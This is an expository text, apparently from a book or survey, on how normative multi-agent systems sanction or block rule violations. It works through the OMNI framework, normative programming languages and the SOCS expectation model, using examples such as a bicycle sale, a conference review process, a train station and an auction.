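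Even if the buyer is sure to be expelled, the seller is left with neither the bicycle nor the money, and expulsion does little harm to an agent that came to buy one bicycle. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017), in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*, point out that an organisation may be able to guarantee a sanction for every violation, but not that the sanction will repair the damage. The surcharge repairs it if the buyer pays, but expulsion does not.

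A seller may also have recourse outside the software. Kollingbaum and Norman argue that deals between business agents are in effect contracts between the human organisations behind them, which will have to answer for carrying them out. A contract's connection to that wider setting provides control and law enforcement. So the seller's owner could pursue the buyer's owner for €510, if it can identify that owner and the sum is worth the effort.

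### Letting a third party hold the bicycle

Dignum and colleagues suggest a different way to settle the same trade when the parties do not trust each other. The seller gives the bicycle to a trusted third party, T. T asks the buyer for the money and, after receiving it, gives the bicycle to the buyer and the money to the seller.

The script for the scene can stay the same, since its landmark requires only that the buyer pay, but the possible endings change. If the seller never hands over the bicycle, the buyer has not paid. If the buyer never pays, T still has the bicycle and can return it. The buyer can no longer end up with both the bicycle and the money, because it does not receive the bicycle until it pays. This is closer to regimentation than to enforcement, because the buyer may be as selfish as before but has no opportunity to take the bicycle without paying. The surcharge is therefore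 no longer needed to protect the seller from non-payment.

Some misconduct remains possible. The seller can still back out if a better offer comes along, and the buyer can still waste the other parties' time by ordering a bicycle and not paying. T may also miss a worn-out gearbox unless it inspects the goods. T briefly holds both the bicycle and the €500, so the opportunity to cheat has moved from the buyer to T. That is an improvement if the society's designer built T, or if T handles so many sales that stealing one bicycle would not be worth losing its reputation.

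Software can also hold the money without a third party. *Safe Remote Purchases*, an example program in the blockchain contract language Vyper, makes both sides lock up deposits. For the €500 bicycle, the seller would lock up €1,000, and the buyer would pay in €1,000, half as the price and half as a deposit. When the buyer confirms that the bicycle has arrived, the program returns €500 to the buyer and sends €1,500 to the seller. Until then neither gets anything back, so a buyer who receives the bicycle but doesn't confirm it loses the €500 deposit.

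But the program checks only whether the buyer has confirmed. A buyer who has received an empty box also recovers €500 by confirming. If the seller expects the buyer to care only about money, it can keep the bicycle, wait for the confirmation and collect the price.

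## A reviewer who misses a deadline: sanctions attached to a role

A conference can give a neglected paper to another reviewer on its committee, whereas the seller in the bicycle sale has only one buyer and, if that buyer never pays, cannot recover the money by expelling it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues use a conference to illustrate their 2005 framework OMNI, the Organizational Model for Normative Institutions. OMNI combines OperA with HarmonIA, a framework for turning an organisation's regulations into procedures that software can carry out. The designer attaches norms to a role and specifies a sanction for each violation, along with instructions for repairing the damage.

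OMNI's developers had only begun to build tools for it, so the conference exists only as a design. Its rules are precise enough to work through by hand, and some have odd consequences.

### What the role contains

The conference belongs to the International Foundation for Multiagent Systems (IFMAS), a non-profit body that promotes science. Its programme committee (PC) reviews the papers that authors submit. The description of a committee member's role has these fields:

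| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Name | PC member |
| Objective | A reviewed paper, with a report |
| Sub-objectives | Paper read; report written; review received by the organisation |
| Rights | Access to the conference-management program |
| Norms | Understand English. Review any assigned paper before its deadline. Refuse, as soon as possible, to review a colleague's paper. |
| Type | External |

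The objective is the result that whoever holds the role should achieve for the society, and the sub-objectives are intermediate states on the way to it. Neither specifies how the agent gets there. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues advise designers not to divide objectives too finely, because an agent that can only carry out one fixed procedure is an ordinary program. The norms narrow the agent's choices by adding deadlines and exceptions.

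Because the role is external, the organisers cannot assume that a member wants good reviews. The agent decides for itself whether to treat the role's objectives as goals or as norms, and how much priority to give them.

### Anne's contract and Bob's

Two agents, Anne and Bob, join the committee. Each signs a social contract with the conference. Anne's contains no special clauses, which makes it a *trivial* contract: she accepts the role exactly as the designer wrote it. Bob negotiates. The conference had five papers per member in mind, and Bob will review only three, so his contract contains one clause:

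`OBLIGED(Bob, max-papers-to-review(3))`

Bob's clause lowers what the conference may demand of him, but it also helps the organisers predict how many reviews they will get. Suppose 50 papers need two reviews each. Twenty members on Anne's terms can supply the 100 reviews. If ten of them negotiate Bob's terms, the committee can supply only 80, and the organisers know early that they need four more members on Anne's terms. If those ten instead signed Anne's contract but did only three reviews each, the organisers would not discover the shortage until the deadline.

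However, the clause does not protect Bob very well, because it puts a duty on him without limiting the person who assigns the papers. If Bob receives a fourth paper, the role's general norm still requires him to review it on time, and that norm does not refer to his contract.

The same gap appears in the framework's other example, a system that allocates donated organs among Spanish hospitals. The standard role requires a hospital to report the result of a transplant within one day. One hospital's agent negotiates a three-day deadline, but the system still records a violation after one day. A report on the second day would meet the contract but still count as a violation. A designer who allows negotiated contracts has to change the violation conditions to match.

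### From a value to a checkable rule

The duty to review on time starts as something much vaguer. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues derive it from the foundation's values in stages:

1. *Value.* The foundation wants to share information, written $D(\mathrm{share(information)})$, where $D$ stands for a desire of the organisation.
2. *Abstract norm.* The value becomes an obligation on the foundation to disseminate research: $O_{\mathrm{IFMAS}}(\mathrm{disseminate(research)})$.
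3. *Concrete norm.* "Disseminate" is too vague to check, so the designer stipulates that, in this organisation, organising a seminar counts as disseminating research. Organising a seminar in turn means sending out a call for papers, getting the papers reviewed and holding a session.
4. *Role norm.* The designer passes the duty to get papers reviewed on to the committee members.
5. *Condition and deadline.* The duty applies only to a member who has received a paper, and the review must come before the deadline.
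6. *Rule.* The designer rewrites the norm as a condition under which a violation occurs.

At the third stage, the foundation's designer has chosen what counts as disseminating research, since the foundation could also do this by publishing a journal. Under a similar stipulation, submitting a paper means sending it only by email or by post.

At the fourth stage, the duty moves from an organisation that wants to share information to a reviewer who may not care about sharing it. OMNI's design accommodates indifferent agents by leaving the value that justified the reviewer's norm out of the norm itself. The foundation is still obliged to get the papers reviewed, so if a member violates the norm by neglecting a paper, the foundation still needs a review of it.

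The designer keeps the links between the stages so an agent can trace a procedure back to the norm behind it. If the upload page fails on the last day, an agent that knows the norm could email its review instead. The links help reviewers who already want to comply, but don't give other reviewers a reason to comply.

### Turning the deadline into a violation

The last stage relies on Meyer's reduction, which defines obligations in terms of violations. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective published in 2019, explains that he adapted the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson and applied it to actions. He starts with prohibition:

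$$F(\alpha) \equiv [\alpha]V$$

An action $\alpha$ is forbidden exactly when performing it leads to a violation, $V$. The conference forbids its organisers to submit papers, so if an organiser submits one, a violation follows.

An obligation is a prohibition on *not* doing something, which gives the formula $O(\alpha) \equiv [\neg\alpha]V$. This formula is harder to apply than a plain prohibition because "not reviewing" doesn't happen at a particular time. In Meyer's logic, a simple action such as "review" stands for every course of events whose next step includes reviewing, and its negation stands for all the others. Taken literally, an obligation to review would therefore be an obligation to review immediately, and a reviewer who did something else first would violate it.

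OMNI therefore uses a separate translation for obligations with a deadline. If an agent must do $\alpha$ before event $\beta$, the rule is:

$$\neg\mathrm{done}(\alpha) \rightarrow [\beta]V$$

If $\alpha$ has not happened, a violation holds as soon as $\beta$ does. For the review, $\alpha$ is handing in the report and $\beta$ is the passing of the deadline $D$:

$$\mathrm{done}(\mathrm{assign}(P, me, D)) \wedge \neg\mathrm{done}(\mathrm{review}(P)) \rightarrow [\mathrm{pass}(D)]\,V4$$

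Here $P$ is the paper and $me$ is whoever holds the role. If Anne has received a paper and has not reviewed it when the deadline passes, a violation of type V4 holds. A program can apply the rule using a list of assignments, a list of reviews and a clock, without knowing what Anne believes or wants.

The violation has a number because a single $V$ for all norms would forbid too much. Meyer notes that any action an agent performs in a state of violation would then count as forbidden unless it ended the violation. If Anne missed one deadline and then reviewed her next paper on time, the second review would be forbidden. Separate markers avoid this and also let the logic handle duties that arise only because somebody has broken an earlier one, such as a duty to apologise for a late review.

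### The record for V4

The rule defines the violation but does not tell anybody what to do about it. For that, the designer writes a record:

| Field | Content for V4 |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | The organisers assigned the paper to this member, the member has not reviewed it, and the deadline has passed. |
| Sanction | Delete the member from the committee list. |
| Side effects | Find a new reviewer, and assign the paper to that reviewer with a new deadline. |
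| Enforcing roles | Organiser, session chair |

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues get the condition in the record from the rule by adding that the deadline has passed. Under the rule, the violation occurs at the moment of the deadline, but the condition describes a state that ends when a late review arrives. Suppose Anne and Bob both hand in their reviews an hour late. If the organiser checks on Anne half an hour after the deadline and on Bob two hours after it, the condition is true of Anne but no longer true of Bob, so the organiser removes Anne and finds nothing wrong with Bob.

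Meyer reports a related problem in his original logic, which judges a sequence of actions only by the state at the end. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that if an agent is permitted to open a door after killing the president, this logic also permits it to kill the president and then open the door. In the conference, the designer could avoid the problem by having a program record the violation when the deadline passes.

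The condition also applies to a reviewer who has done what the role requires. A member who receives a colleague's paper must refuse it by the next day or commit violation V5. If Anne refuses such a paper, she has still received it and not reviewed it, so when the deadline passes she meets the condition for V4 and loses her place on the committee. She can satisfy both rules as written only by refusing the paper and then reviewing it anyway. The designer could fix this by making an exception for refused papers.

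**Sanction.** Like expulsion from a marketplace, removal from the committee influences only a member that values its place. An agent might have joined just to get access to the conference-management program and read competitors' papers before publication. By the deadline it has read them, so the threat of removal no longer influences it. OMNI has no way to measure how much a particular agent minds being removed, so the designer has to guess whether the sanction is large enough.

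**Side effects** are the actions that counteract the violation, and they do not depend on the reviewer. Suppose that each reviewer independently neglects an assigned paper with a probability of one in five, and that none of them cares about removal. Without reassignment, 20% of the reviews never arrive. One round of reassignment reduces the share to 4% and a second to 0.8%, so the conference gets nearly all of its reviews even though the sanction deters nobody.

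Reassigning the paper requires time and willing substitutes. The new deadline has to fall before the organisers decide which papers to accept, and the record does not cover cases where this is impossible. The extra work tends to fall on reliable members, and if every substitute neglects the paper, reassignment only produces more violations. The framework allows for selfish agents but assumes that agents who take up a role will eventually realise its objectives. Reassignment works only if this is true of enough of them.

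It also requires a task that somebody else can do. When a hospital fails to report the result of a transplant, the sanction is to request the result again and inform the board of the transplant organisation. The only side effect is an entry in an incident log. No other hospital knows how the patient is doing, so the organisation cannot get the report from another hospital.

One of the sample contracts for the review process treats missing reviews differently. If a paper does not have both its reviews by the deadline, the programme chair may accept it. (This is a permission in the formula but an obligation in the accompanying text.) This keeps the conference on schedule but sacrifices the quality that reviewing is supposed to protect. If the chair were obliged to accept, a reviewer could get a friend's paper into the programme by not submitting a review, an opportunity that reassignment removes.

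The enforcing roles are the organiser and the session chair, who are responsible for detecting V4. The session chair is a strange choice because that role regulates conference sessions, which take place long after the reviews are due. The record does not specify which of them deletes the member or looks for a substitute.

### Norms about motives

A clock can settle whether a review is late but not whether the reviewer was impartial, which is why the conference asks for objective reasons instead. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues do not write out the rule for this duty. In the form they use for deadlines, it might be:

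$$\neg\mathrm{done}(\mathrm{give\_reasons}(P)) \rightarrow [\mathrm{recommend}(P)]V$$

A reviewer breaks the rule by recommending acceptance or rejection without first giving reasons. The organisers can check this, but a biased reviewer can still comply by giving plausible reasons, and a fair reviewer can break the rule by forgetting to enter any. The rule is still somewhat useful because written reasons give the chair or the author something to challenge, and a biased reviewer has to find a complaint that seems valid to someone who has read the paper.

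The norm about colleagues can also substitute for a norm against bias, because it is much easier to establish whether a reviewer and an author work together than whether the reviewer is partial. But the norm excludes colleagues who would have been fair and admits friends and rivals who work elsewhere.

The detailed role description lists three norms but only two violations, V4 for missing a deadline and V5 for failing to refuse a colleague's paper. It has no rule for the third norm, that members must understand English, so an agent that cannot understand English breaks the norm without a recorded violation. The organisers could set a language test, but they would then be enforcing a duty to pass the test, not a duty to understand English.

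Even V4 leaves out much of what the conference needs from a reviewer. Reading the paper is one of the role's sub-objectives, but V4 depends only on whether the member has reviewed it, and the simplest evidence of that is a report. If removal from the committee is a serious threat, a selfish reviewer has a reason to submit a report by the deadline, but no reason to read the paper if a few generic sentences are enough.

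Those sentences may harm the conference more than a missing review would. The organisers find a new reviewer when a review is missing, but if a worthless one arrives on time, V4 does not occur and nobody looks for a replacement. A stronger sanction could therefore reduce the number of missing reviews but leave more papers without a proper review. To prevent this, the organisers would have to judge the content of each review, which is much harder than checking whether it arrived on time.

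### The organisers' cooperation

OMNI treats a violation differently depending on who commits it. *External violations* come from agents that joined from outside, such as Anne and Bob. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues do not assume that these agents will follow the norms, so the institution's own agents watch for illegal states and respond. *Internal violations* come from those institutional agents. The designer fully controls how they are built, and Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues expect them to agree fully with the organisation's objectives. "Police agents" still watch for internal violations, but only as a safety check in case one of the society's own programs malfunctions.

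The V4 record depends mainly on this assumption. Reassignment does not need the late reviewer's cooperation, but somebody must notice the missing review, choose a substitute and set a new deadline. If the organiser does none of this, the reviewer keeps its place and the paper remains unreviewed. OMNI thus presumes that enforcers will cooperate, and the conference example has no corresponding record for an organiser who ignores V4.

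The presumption is reasonable for a program that the designer wrote and tested. It fits the conference less well, because conference organisers are people with interests of their own, such as careers and friendships. The ban on submissions by organisers suggests that these interests could tempt them to exploit their position.

Some enforcers in OMNI also need cooperation from the agents they watch. In societies organised as networks, a monitoring agent acts only if both parties to a contract ask for one and then agree to let it check their actions and to submit to its sanctions. An agent that plans to cheat can decline. The other party may take this as a warning and refuse the deal, but if it goes ahead, nobody monitors the contract.

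The designers of a society usually build its institutional agents, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also consider letting an outsider fill an institutional role. They require the outsider to comply fully with the role description and do not let it negotiate additional clauses. Anne joined the committee on the same terms, which did not ensure that she would review her papers. An outside organiser would likewise need a sanction attached to its role and someone willing to apply it.

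## A conference system that fines authors: sanctions as program rules

In OMNI's conference, an organiser still had to notice a missing review and act on it. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer (2009) designed a programming language in which the conference software applies the norms itself. In their example, the software records a fine of €250 against any author who uploads a paper longer than 15 pages.

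Dastani, Grossi and colleagues had already published a simpler language of this kind in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. Their example is a train station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform. Both languages treat the organisation as a separate program that reacts to what the agents do, and neither requires the agents to understand the norms.

### Brute facts, institutional facts and three kinds of rule

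The languages take a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. That a paper has 17 pages is a *brute fact*, which would be true whatever rules the conference had. That its author has committed a violation is an *institutional fact*, which is true only because the conference has a page limit. The program stores the two kinds separately and connects them by rules:

- An *effect rule* specifies when an agent can perform an action and how the action changes the brute facts.
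- A *counts-as rule* derives institutional facts, such as violations, from the current situation. Its conditions are usually brute facts, but they can include other institutional facts.
- A *sanction rule* works in the opposite direction. Its conditions are institutional facts, and its results are new brute facts, such as a fine.

OMNI's designer also used "counts as", but only on paper, to decide that organising a seminar counts as disseminating research. The conference system applies its counts-as rules while it is running.

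In simplified notation, the page limit needs one rule of each kind:

| Kind | Rule | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | `{open} upload(A, P, N) {paper(A, P, N)}` | While submissions are open, author A can upload paper P with N pages, and the system then stores it. |
| Counts-as | `paper(A, P, N), N > 15 ⇒ viol(A, P)` | Having submitted more than 15 pages counts as a violation. |
| Sanction | `viol(A, P) ⇒ fined(A, 250)` | An author in violation has a fine of €250. |

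### One upload, step by step

Suppose an author called Carol uploads a paper of 17 pages, `p1`. The facts change as follows:

| Moment | Brute facts | Institutional facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the upload | `open` | None |
| After the effect rule | `open`, `paper(carol, p1, 17)` | None |
| After the counts-as rule | `open`, `paper(carol, p1, 17)` | `viol(carol, p1)` |
| After the sanction rule | `open`, `paper(carol, p1, 17)`, `fined(carol, 250)` | `viol(carol, p1)` |

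Under the execution rule of Dastani and colleagues' language, all of this happens in a single step. No agent can act between the upload and the fine, so Carol cannot avoid the fine by quickly replacing the file. OMNI's record for late reviews lacked this protection, because the outcome could depend on when the organiser looked.

After every action, the program recomputes the institutional facts from the brute facts, so it does not store violations. If Carol later replaces her paper with a 15-page version, the violation disappears, but the fine remains because it is a brute fact and no rule deletes it.

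If Carol leaves the overlong paper in place, the program derives the violation and applies the sanction rule again after the next action by anyone in the conference. This does not increase what she owes, because the facts form a set, and adding `fined(carol, 250)` to a set that already contains it changes nothing. For the same reason, she can upload a second overlong paper without a further fine. To impose a fine for each paper, a designer has to include the paper in the fact, for example as `fined(carol, p1, 250)`.

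### Positions

When Carol registers as an author, the conference gives her a *position*, which is her own instance of the author role. The designer writes the role once, and a conference with a hundred authors has a hundred author positions.

In the 2004 account of role enactment, the agent stored the role's goals and rules internally. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer instead make the position part of the organisation. This suits a society of agents whose internals are hidden, because the conference can read and control its own records. An agent's position therefore stays the same even if the agent deletes everything it knows about reviewing.

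An agent can reach the conference's shared state, including the papers and reviews, only through a position it holds. Carol's program, for example, has to upload the paper as the holder of an author position and cannot write to the database directly.

This restriction also helps the rules work. Dastani and colleagues assume that the organisation can observe every action by the agents and that its own program determines what each action does. Both assumptions are reasonable for uploads that go through a position, but neither would hold for an email in which an author asks a reviewer for a favourable report.

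*Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?*, by Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, had treated roles more simply. In that paper, a role is only a label, and the program records which agents have taken it up. A label is enough to make a norm apply to reviewers and not to authors, but a position can also have conditions for entering and leaving it.

### A reviewer's entry and exit

An agent can take up a reviewer's position only if it has been invited and agrees to do at least three reviews. It can leave the position only after uploading its reviews.

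Suppose the organisers have invited an agent called Dan. He gets a position if he agrees to do three reviews, but not if he offers to do only two. An agent without an invitation cannot get a position even by promising ten.

The two parts of the entry condition differ in how well they screen applicants. Dan cannot fake an invitation if the conference checks its own list. His agreement, like an applicant's claims to a gatekeeper, is weak evidence of how he will behave. But it establishes that he has accepted the duty, and the conference needs that acceptance to hold him to it.

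Dan can exit formally only after he has submitted the reviews to the system. But, like an auction that refuses a resignation, the conference can't stop his program from going silent and leaving the reviews missing. The condition influences Dan only if he wants something that requires a formal exit, such as an invitation next year.

### Keeping sanctions out of the role

The conference program puts the €250 fine in a sanction rule, separate from the code for the author role, although authors are the agents who pay it. This makes the program easier to change, because the organisers can raise the fine to €300 by editing only that rule. If reviewers can also submit papers, the same rule can apply to them without a second copy.

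Some norms also involve more than one role. A ban on reviewing a colleague's paper, for example, concerns the relation between a reviewer and an author, so neither role is the obvious place to define its sanction.

Keeping fines separate from positions matters most when an agent leaves. The program stores Carol's fine as one of the conference's own facts, so the fine can remain after her author position is deleted. If the program stored the fine inside that position, deleting the position would also delete the debt.

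### Blocking an action instead of fining it

A designer can also use these rules to regiment a norm. The languages reserve a violation label, `viol⊥`, for situations the program must never allow. In the train station, being on the platform without a ticket is an ordinary violation with a €10 fine, but being on a train without a ticket leads to `viol⊥`.

If the conference replaced `viol(A, P)` with `viol⊥` in its counts-as rule, Carol's upload would go like this:

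1. The program works out which brute facts would hold after the upload. They would include `paper(carol, p1, 17)`.
2. It applies the counts-as rules to these facts and derives `viol⊥`.
3. It rejects the upload and leaves the facts as they were before. The sanction rule does not apply, so there is no fine.

Carol can still try to upload the paper, much as a computer user can try to open a file without permission. Tinnemeier and colleagues use this comparison with an operating system to explain that blocking does not require control over the agent's internals. Blocking also works whether or not Carol cares about money or knows about the page limit.

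Blocking requires the organisation to determine what an action will lead to before the action takes effect. A conference can count pages before it accepts a file, but it cannot easily tell then whether the author has invented the results, so it has to allow the upload and respond if somebody finds out later.

When a designer could either fine a violation or block it, the choice depends on how harmful the violation is. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini recommend blocking, which they call regimentation, for norms that the designer wants agents to follow in every case. Tinnemeier and colleagues distinguish undesirable situations that the organisation will tolerate from those it will not, and they value fines partly because fines leave agents some freedom. A 16-page paper is probably tolerable. An author with an important proof on the last page might willingly pay €250 to include it, and the conference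 might welcome both the proof and the money. Blocking is better suited to a rule against authors changing the reviews of their own papers, because no fine would make the altered reviews useful.

Convenience can also matter. In Dastani and colleagues' example, the platform is open and people who enter without a ticket are fined, because checking each passenger at the entrance would cause queues.

Fines and blocks can interact badly. Suppose the organisers want to stop debtors from submitting papers, and write a rule under which any unpaid fine leads to `viol⊥`. The program checks for `viol⊥` before it adds sanctions, so it accepts Carol's long paper and then records her fine, which puts the conference in a forbidden situation. When Dan tries to upload a review, the program rejects it because Carol's fine would still be unpaid afterwards. It rejects every agent's actions until somebody performs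 one that removes the fine. The organisers should have made having no unpaid fines a precondition for uploading a paper, which would affect only Carol.

### What has been proved

Because the rules have a precise meaning, researchers can prove some properties of a program before any agent joins. Dastani and colleagues developed a logic for this purpose and proved it sound and weakly complete. Soundness means that everything derivable from the axioms is true in all the models that the logic describes, and weak completeness means that every single formula true in all those models is derivable. They use the train station to illustrate three properties:

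- A passenger who enters without a ticket gets a fine.
- A passenger who buys a ticket and then enters can reach the platform without a fine.
- A passenger without a ticket cannot enter the platform and then board a train.

They write the last property as follows:

$$\neg\mathrm{at\_platform} \wedge \neg\mathrm{in\_train} \wedge \neg\mathrm{ticket} \rightarrow [\mathrm{enter};\mathrm{embark}]\,\bot$$

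The expression $[\rho]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible execution of $\rho$. Since the contradiction $\bot$ never holds, the formula means that no execution of "enter, then embark" is possible from this starting point. In the proof, entering does not provide a ticket, so the passenger would still lack one after boarding. Being on a train without a ticket leads to `viol⊥`, which an axiom of the logic equates with a contradiction.

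However, the published axioms are too strong. One of them makes an action possible whenever its precondition holds, and the precondition for boarding is only that the passenger is on the platform and not yet on a train. The axioms therefore imply that a passenger on the platform without a ticket can board, although the proof has established the opposite. That makes the situation on the platform contradictory. The passenger can reach that situation by entering, so the starting situation is contradictory too, and anything follows from a contradiction. The language's execution rule avoids this problem because it also requires that the result of an action not contain `viol⊥`. The axiom needs at least the same exception before a designer can learn much about the station from the proof.

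In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009) found that the execution rule guarantees blocking by construction, provided that the system does not start in a forbidden situation. It does not guarantee sanctions, because a sanction can cause a new violation. In their example, a driver goes through a red light and the system withdraws the fine from the driver's bank account. If this takes the account below the bank's limit, the driver has also broken the bank's rules and should pay a further fee. But the program applies its counts-as rules, then its sanction rules, and finishes the step without checking for new violations.

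The paper proposes an alternative that keeps applying both kinds of rule until nothing changes. This catches the overdraft, but it might never finish if the rules are badly written, so the paper also gives conditions on the rules that ensure it finishes.

The guarantee also depends on when the program checks for violations. Aştefănoaei and colleagues consider systems in which monitoring runs separately from the agents' actions, as in a shop without constant camera supervision. Someone could take an item without paying and put it back before the next check, and the system would never record a violation. If sanctions also run separately, the system may keep postponing them, so the designer has to add a fairness condition requiring the program to eventually apply any rule that remains applicable.

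Aştefănoaei and colleagues also tested the station with a model checker, a tool that automatically searches a system's possible executions for one that breaks a given property. Their passenger had a fixed plan to enter and board without buying a ticket. The model checker showed that the passenger would be fined on the platform. When the researchers left out the blocking rule, it found an execution in which the passenger boarded without a ticket. With the rule restored, the passenger could not do this, but the system deadlocked because the plan did not include buying a ticket.

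Tests that treat agents as black boxes can miss mistakes in the organisation's own rules. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, checked an organisation together with prototype agents whose internal programs the model checker could inspect. They discovered an error in the organisation's code only when they attempted this kind of check. They suggest that designers could also publish a verified, norm-abiding prototype as an optional guide for outside developers.

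### Recording a fine and collecting it

The properties proved about fines concern what the program records, and they can hold without any money changing hands. In the station program of Dastani and colleagues, the sanction is the fact `fined10`, but they write `pay10` in the property to be proved. The model checker likewise treats a passenger as paying when a fact named `pay-fee-ticket` appears in the system's records.

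The same is true of `fined(carol, 250)`. If Carol does not care about the conference's records, the fact alone gives her no reason to shorten her paper. The conference needs access to her money, for instance through a credit card it can charge. Even then the charge might fail, as it would for the driver with an empty account.

The designer can add a rule for unpaid fines. Aştefănoaei and colleagues mention such a rule for speeding, where failing to pay the fine on time counts as another violation. But if the sanction for that violation is a larger fine, Carol can ignore it too, just as the buyer of the bicycle could ignore the surcharge. Eventually the program has to impose a sanction that it can carry out without her cooperation.

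A conference controls which papers stay in its database, and most authors value having theirs there. Dennis and colleagues describe a sanction that removes a paper over the page limit. The conference could also delete Carol's paper if she has not paid the fine by a certain date. She would then have a reason to pay if publication were worth more than €250 to her.

The main example from Dennis and colleagues shows this kind of control more fully. Five agents sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two chopsticks to eat. If every agent picks up the chopstick on its left and waits for the other, nobody eats. The norms therefore require some agents to start with the right-hand chopstick and others with the left-hand one. An agent that holds only the wrong chopstick loses its food, so it cannot eat even if it gets the other one.

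The punishment is also reversible. Another rule gives food as a reward to any agent that has no food and holds no sticks. An offender can therefore get its food back by putting down the stick, which the other agents need it to do. The program can carry out both the punishment and the reward itself because the food exists only as a fact in its records.

Like the auction's fine, these sanctions can deter an agent only if it knows about them. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues address this by connecting a language for organisations to a language for agents that can reason about norms. The two share a data store of current norms and sanctions. This helps developers who choose the agent language, but an open conference cannot require outsiders to use it.

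The timing of Carol's €250 fine matters as well. The conference can refuse to publish her paper until she pays. If it publishes the paper first, it gives up its best means of making her pay.

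## Expectations checked against observed events: the SOCS model

The conference program could record Carol's fine at once because her upload went through the conference's own software. Agents also exchange messages, which a society can often observe without controlling. The European research project SOCS (Societies Of ComputeeS) developed a model for this situation in the early 2000s. A "computee" is an agent that reasons with computational logic, but the model also allows other kinds of agents.

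In *A logic-based approach to model interaction amongst computees*, Mello, Torroni and colleagues (2003) adopted a definition of openness that shares the Utrecht assumptions of hidden internals and separate goals. It also assumes that nobody can predict the members' behaviour. They note that members may therefore be non-cooperative.

SOCS defines a message's meaning by the later events that others may demand once it is sent. Mello and colleagues rejected a common alternative, used in the agent language KQML, in which an agent that tells another agent something is supposed to believe it. An agent's internals are hidden, so no observer can check whether it does.

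### Events, expectations and rules

The society keeps a history of what has happened and a set of expectations about what should happen. It needs three expressions:

- `H(e, t)` means that event `e` happened at time `t`.
- `E(e, t)` is a *positive expectation*, meaning that `e` should happen at `t`.
- `EN(e, t)` is a *negative expectation*, meaning that `e` should not happen at `t`. (The 2003 report writes it `NE`.)

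These expectations are demands, not forecasts. An expectation can specify a range of times, and one matching event within that range is enough to fulfil a positive expectation or break a negative one.

Rules called *social integrity constraints* generate the expectations. Mello and colleagues give the example of a question that calls for a yes or a no. In simplified notation, and within a single conversation, two of the rules are:

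```
H(ask(X, Y), t1) → E(yes(Y, X), t2) or E(no(Y, X), t2), where t2 is later than t1

H(yes(Y, X), t1) → EN(no(Y, X), t2), for every t2
```

The first rule is that if X asks Y a question, Y should later answer yes or no. The second is that an agent that answers yes should not also answer no, and the third is the reverse.

Because of the "or", one history can produce several alternative sets of expectations. A set is fulfilled if every positive expectation in it has a matching event and no negative expectation has one. The agents have complied if at least one consistent set is fulfilled; otherwise, there is a violation.

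In OMNI's conference, Anne lost her place as a reviewer after correctly refusing a colleague's paper. A rule that allowed alternatives, expecting either a review by the deadline or a refusal by the next day, would have counted her refusal as compliance. The rule would need a further condition to stop reviewers from refusing papers by strangers.

Badly written rules can make compliance impossible. In another example from Mello and colleagues, anyone told "start" should pass and anyone told "stop" should not. Thomas tells Yves to start, and David tells him to stop. Yves has a positive and a negative expectation about the same event, so no consistent set of expectations exists. Mello and colleagues treat this as a mistake in the design of the society. But their definition of a violation requires only that no consistent set be fulfilled, which is always true when none exists. A society that applied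 the definition literally would record a violation whatever Yves did, so its designer should rule out such cases before attaching punishments to violations.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The Utrecht models express norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, translated its basic notions into expectations. The auction examples here are added for illustration:

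| Deontic notion | Expectation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is obligatory | `E(A)` | The auctioneer must answer a bid. |
| A is forbidden | `EN(A)` | The auctioneer must not declare a bid both winning and losing. |
| A is permitted | `¬EN(A)` | An agent may place a bid. |
| Omitting A is permitted | `¬E(A)` | An agent may decline to bid. |

Alberti and colleagues add constraints to reproduce the relations between these notions in deontic logic. For example, one constraint excludes any set that contains both `E(A)` and `EN(A)`, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Another, `E(A) → ¬EN(A)`, makes everything that is obligatory also permitted.

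The translation also covers the Utrecht notation for a conditional obligation with a deadline. Alberti and colleagues turn "once asked, agent $a$ must answer within two time units" into a single rule in which the request creates an expectation about the answer. The simpler Utrecht definition could oblige a buyer to repaint its own bicycle. SOCS avoids this problem because an expectation arises only when a rule generates it.

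The two approaches still differ in their underlying semantics, for example in how they treat alternatives. Deontic logic usually makes a whole disjunction obligatory, $O(A \lor B)$, which is weaker than $O(A) \lor O(B)$. SOCS can express only a disjunction of separate expectations, $E(A) \lor E(B)$. The difference matters little when checking behaviour, because an agent that does either A or B fulfils one of the alternative sets of expectations.

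Alberti and colleagues also distinguish testing an expectation from forcing it. The fulfilment test checks whether `E(A) → H(A)` holds of the history. If a designer adds the same formula to the society's own rules, the result is regimentation, because the software would then have to make the event happen. It might do that for a message it sends itself, but adding a formula cannot make an outside bidder pay.

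*Deon+*, by Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma, later extended the mapping to distinguish obligations that hold at some time in a period from those that hold throughout it. For example, a buyer has to pay once before Friday, whereas a warehouse has to stay locked all night.

### A bid that nobody answers

Mello and colleagues give a rule by which an auctioneer who has opened an auction and then received a bid should reply that the bid has won or lost. Their rule has no time limit. Adding the limit of ten time units from another of their examples gives the following rule, again in simplified notation, for an auctioneer A and a bidder B:

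```
H(open(A, item), t0) and H(bid(B, item, price), t1), where t0 < t1
  → E(answer(A, B, win), t2) or E(answer(A, B, lose), t2), where t1 < t2 ≤ t1 + 10
```

Suppose that an auctioneer offers a camera, a bidder offers €200, and the auctioneer never replies:

| Time | Event | Expectations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The auctioneer opens the auction. | None, because the rule also needs a bid. |
| 5 | The bidder offers €200. | The auctioneer should answer "win" or "lose" at some time from 6 to 15. |
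| 6 to 14 | None | The expectation is still pending. |
| 15 | None | The last permitted time passes, and the missing answer becomes a violation. |

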